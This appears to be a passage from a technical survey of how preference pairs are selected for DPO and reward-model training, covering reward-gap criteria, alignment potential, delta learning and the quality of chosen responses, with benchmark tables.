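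Xiao and colleagues also propose a simpler recipe, which pairs the best of all the samples, as the chosen response, with the lowest-scoring of five random ones, as the rejected response. They use the lowest of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below, which is still within the range that worked well. Results with this recipe generally improved as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, whereas results with best-against-worst pairs stopped improving.

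### Small gaps measured by a language model

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit-reward gaps. They computed the gaps using a Llama 3 8B model that had already gone through preference training, with its earlier checkpoint as the reference model, rather than using the model they were about to train.

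They ranked the pairs in four datasets by this gap, chosen minus rejected, and kept the lowest 10%. They then used DPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 2.6%.

| Dataset | Pairs available | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
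| SHP | 385,000 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the pairs by about a point on every dataset. They also matched or beat the full datasets, but on Skywork a random tenth beat the full dataset too, so some of that advantage comes from training on fewer pairs.

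Because the ranking keeps the sign of the gap, it first selects pairs where the selecting model disagrees with the label. These include pairs the model gets wrong, which may be useful to learn from, but also pairs that are mislabeled.

### Why both kinds of advice can work

Let *h* be the policy's own gap, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the policy in the direction

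β · σ(−h) · [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)].

The part in square brackets makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight σ(−h) is the same as in the Bradley-Terry loss. The weight is 0.02 when the policy favours the chosen response by 4 logits and 0.98 when it favours the rejected one by 4 logits.

The judge's gap does not appear in this formula, but it affects how often the label is right. Suppose judges prefer response A to response B at rate *p*, and let *h* now be the policy's gap in favour of A. Averaged over possible labels, the push towards A has weight

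p σ(−h) − (1 − p) σ(h) = p − σ(h).

The push from a single label varies around this average with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

| Judges' gap (logits) | Policy's own gap (logits) | Average push towards the better response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

For the near tie in the first row, the average push equals its standard error after about 100 labels. In the second row, the responses are clearly different to judges but not to the policy. A single label gives a strong push, which is in the right direction 98% of the time. Once the policy has learned the difference, as in the third row, the pushes from further labels on the pair average to zero.

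A pair's label is more reliable when an outside scorer gives the two responses very different scores, and the policy has more to learn from the pair when its own scores for them are close. RPO and *Finding the Sweet Spot* measure the gap with an outside scorer.

Qi and colleagues justify their method by noting that, among pairs the policy already ranks correctly, the gradient weight is largest when the gap is near zero. Strictly, this argument applies to the gap measured by the model being trained, which is zero for every pair at the start of DPO. They selected pairs with a different but closely related model, so many of the same pairs probably had small gaps under both. The labels came from human votes or other scorers. In UltraFeedback, for example, each pair contains a highly rated response and a poorly rated one. Many of the selected pairs therefore probably had a clear winner according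 to the original judge.

### Subtracting one gap from the other

Huang, Wu and colleagues combine both gaps in one score. If DPO fitted an outside scorer's rewards perfectly, the policy's own gap would equal the outside gap, so the difference between them measures how much the policy still has to learn. Their score, called alignment potential, is

|outside gap| − |policy's own gap|.

The absolute values guard against bad labels. In the example with gaps of 6.2 and −5.5, the prompt asked what Zulu soldiers were called. The correct reply was "No answer" because the passage did not say, but ArmoRM scored a wrong answer higher. Simple subtraction gives this pair 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average, which would make it look extremely valuable. With absolute values, the pair scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

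Huang, Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 check 1,000 labels from the top tenth of pairs under each version. It agreed with clearly more of the labels under the version with absolute values. The disadvantage of that version is that it also gives a pair a low score when the policy is wrong and the label is correct. The last row of the gradient table is an example of such a pair, where the correct label would change the policy most.

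DPO's implicit reward is zero before training, so the researchers used the reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO's reward is a constant times the response's average log-probability per token. It measures how likely the policy already is to write the response, which may have little to do with quality. The researchers also divided each gap by its standard deviation across the dataset and gave the policy's gap an adjustable weight, so the score they used is not a difference in logits.

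For the main test, they used SimPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. The models generated the responses themselves, and ArmoRM labelled them. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the Arena Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. This selection also beat choosing pairs only for a wide gap under the outside reward model or only for a small gap under the policy itself. The ranking of methods stayed the same when they labelled pairs with a different reward model or trained Gemma with DPO.

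The advantage over the outside gap was less consistent in a second experiment. The researchers started with pairs for 10,000 prompts, had the language model rewrite the prompts, and added 10,000 pairs for the rewritten prompts. The table shows Arena Hard win rates.

| Pairs added | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 24.2% | 46.0% | 45.2% |
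| More UltraFeedback prompts, no selection | 35.0% | 28.5% | 56.4% | 53.5% |
| Rewritten prompts, widest outside gap | 31.4% | 32.6% | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Rewritten prompts, highest alignment potential | 35.4% | 34.6% | 56.6% | 60.9% |

Selecting pairs by alignment potential instead of the outside gap raised Llama's scores by 2 to 4 points but made almost no difference for Gemma. With DPO, adding more UltraFeedback prompts worked about as well.

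Huang, Wu and colleagues also prove that selecting the pairs with the largest error in the policy's reward gap can more than halve the number of training steps. If V is the variance of the policy's reward errors across responses, the squared error in the gap averages 2V for a random pair but is at least 4V for the pair with the largest error. The proof assumes that the exact preference rates are known and that each response has its own adjustable score. It also uses the signed difference, so its selection rule favours the strong disagreements that the practical version avoids.

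### The quality of the chosen response

The quality gap between two responses can be wide because the chosen one is very good or because the rejected one is very bad. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, using an existing reward model to sort the responses into five quality levels.

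Training on pairs with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 36.5%. The win rate was 33.6% when the rejected response was the second-best instead, and 25.8% when the chosen response was the second-worst and the rejected response was still the worst.

They also built datasets in which they could change the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same.

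| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate rises with the quality of the chosen responses throughout the table. More than tripling the gap with the same chosen responses raised the win rate by only 0.8 points. The effect of quality was much smaller on school mathematics problems, where accuracy ranged from 78% to 81%.

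Pan and colleagues give a reason for this result when the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current policy. The average of ∇ log π over a policy's own samples is zero, because its probabilities always add up to 1. If β is small, the gradient weight stays close to 0.5, so the rejected part of the update averages to nearly zero, and the full update is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

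Better prompts can also improve the chosen responses. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) had a language model write two responses to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions. If the lower of the two responses' ArmoRM scores fell below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote the instruction, and the model responded again. Training Llama 3 8B with DPO on the resulting pairs gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 18.8%, versus 11.9% with the original instructions. Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. Discarding Llama's weak instructions instead of rewriting them lowered its win rate to 9.0%.

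Lee and colleagues found that clearer instructions improved both the best and the worst responses. They argue that this gives the policy better examples and avoids rejected responses that are trivially bad. When the rejected response is trivially bad, the policy soon separates the pair by a wide margin, and the pair's weight σ(−h) falls close to zero. Their experiment does not show how much each effect contributes. They also did not select pairs by gap, so the result is not evidence for choosing near ties.

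### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a strong model can learn from pairs of weak responses, so the quality of the chosen response does not strictly limit the policy. They removed responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained two Llama models on the rest. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

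| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Both models got worse when trained to imitate the weaker responses, but improved slightly when trained on the difference between those responses, which Geng and colleagues call the delta.

A formula that Pan and colleagues derive helps explain why. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent, fully fitted DPO multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by

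(frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β),

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the same ratio that determines the learned score in best-of-N data.

Suppose the policy answers 60% of a set of problems correctly. Two weaker language models answer 50% and 40% correctly, and the developer always labels the 50% model's answer as chosen. Half the pairs then contain one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer is chosen in 60% of these, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the policy treats all correct answers alike and β is 1, its odds of answering correctly also rise by a factor of 1.5, which brings its accuracy to 69%. If β is 0.1, the factor is 58 and the accuracy is 99%. Fine-tuning the policy on only the chosen answers would instead move its accuracy towards 50%.

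In practice, gains are much smaller because the policy has to learn what the correct answers have in common. Still, the formula contradicts Pan and colleagues' view that a policy is unlikely to become much better than the chosen responses it is trained on.

Training can also push the policy too far in the preferred direction. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, and it turned almost every word into a heading. Training on pairs with three headings in both responses left the average at 6.1, and training it to prefer two headings to three reduced the average to 1.1.

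Geng and colleagues' largest experiment simplified the preference data behind Tulu 3. The original developers had used strong models to write the responses and spent about $10,000 on scoring them with GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues instead labeled every response by Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and every response by Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without checking which was better. A policy trained on these pairs matched Tulu 3 across 11 benchmarks.

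Geng and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses only need to be about as good as the starting model's own, and that beyond this point the gap matters most. Pan and colleagues started from the same model and found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues saw the clearest effect of chosen quality on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers and good examples can teach a style that the judge favours. Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests, including mathematics and factual knowledge.

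*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a large-scale use of delta learning. The developers paired chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For their instruction-following model, they added pairs that a GPT model had judged. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so in the chat and multi-turn data the developers kept only pairs in which the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

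A large difference in model size does not guarantee an improvement. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports average benchmark changes between −0.1% and +0.7% across five sets of results for the same two Qwen3 models. When a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the 32-billion-parameter model in that pair, the changes ranged from −1.0% to +1.6%. Style may be one reason a large difference does not always help, since Huang and Goyal's policy fell below its starting point when one model always supplied the chosen response.

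### Whether very difficult pairs do harm

The evidence that small gaps themselves damage a policy is weak. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, training on pairs of two high-scoring responses still raised the win rate from 23.8% to 28.4%, and none of the 21 pairings made any of the four models worse than before DPO. RPO's pairs with a gap of one constraint also improved the model. The main problem with these pairs was that they improved the models less than pairs with wider gaps could have.

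Wrong labels and poor chosen responses do harm the trained model. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. In one of Pan and colleagues' datasets, training on pairs that preferred the second-worst response to the worst lowered instruction-following accuracy from 74.3% to 66.5%. Preferring the best to the second-best lowered it only to 72.1%, about the same as preferring the best to the worst. Small gaps are therefore most harmful when the scorer often ranks the two responses in the wrong order or when both responses are poor.

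Two responses can also be too similar in content. As *Unintentional Unalignment* showed, DPO may then make both of them less likely.

### Training a separate reward model on the same pairs

Qi and colleagues tested their selected pairs on reward models as well as policies. They trained Gemma 2 2B with the Bradley-Terry loss and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
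|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

For training reward models, the selected pairs again beat random ones on every dataset. But the full dataset gave the best reward model in three of the four cases, whereas for policies the selected tenth had matched or beaten it. On Skywork's reasoning questions, the reward model reached 84% with all the data but only 61% with the selected pairs and 63% with random ones. A reward model may need more pairs to cover all the kinds of response it has to compare.

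The reasoning about gradients also applies to reward models, because their loss weights pairs in the same way. A pair gives a strong and reliable update when the judge's preference is clear but the reward model gives the two responses similar scores.

The chosen response probably doesn't matter to a reward model in the same way it matters to DPO. DPO makes the policy more likely to write something like the chosen response, so that response is partly an example to imitate. A reward model generates no text, and its loss depends only on the difference between two scores. It needs good responses in its training data to learn how to rank them, but they can be on either side of a pair. Training on pairs of the best and second-best responses did little for a policy, but it could help a reward model that has to pick the best of many good answers.

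The headings experiment would also turn out differently with a reward model, because DPO changes what the language model writes during the same training that teaches the preference. A reward model trained on the same pairs would probably give higher scores to responses with more headings, but no response would change until a developer used those scores. Before using them, the developer could test the reward model on responses with 80 headings and add labels that correct it.

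Very bad rejected responses may also be more useful for training a reward model than for training a policy directly. A policy that almost never writes gibberish gains little from learning to avoid it. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy can drift towards strange text, and a reward model that has never seen such text might score it highly.
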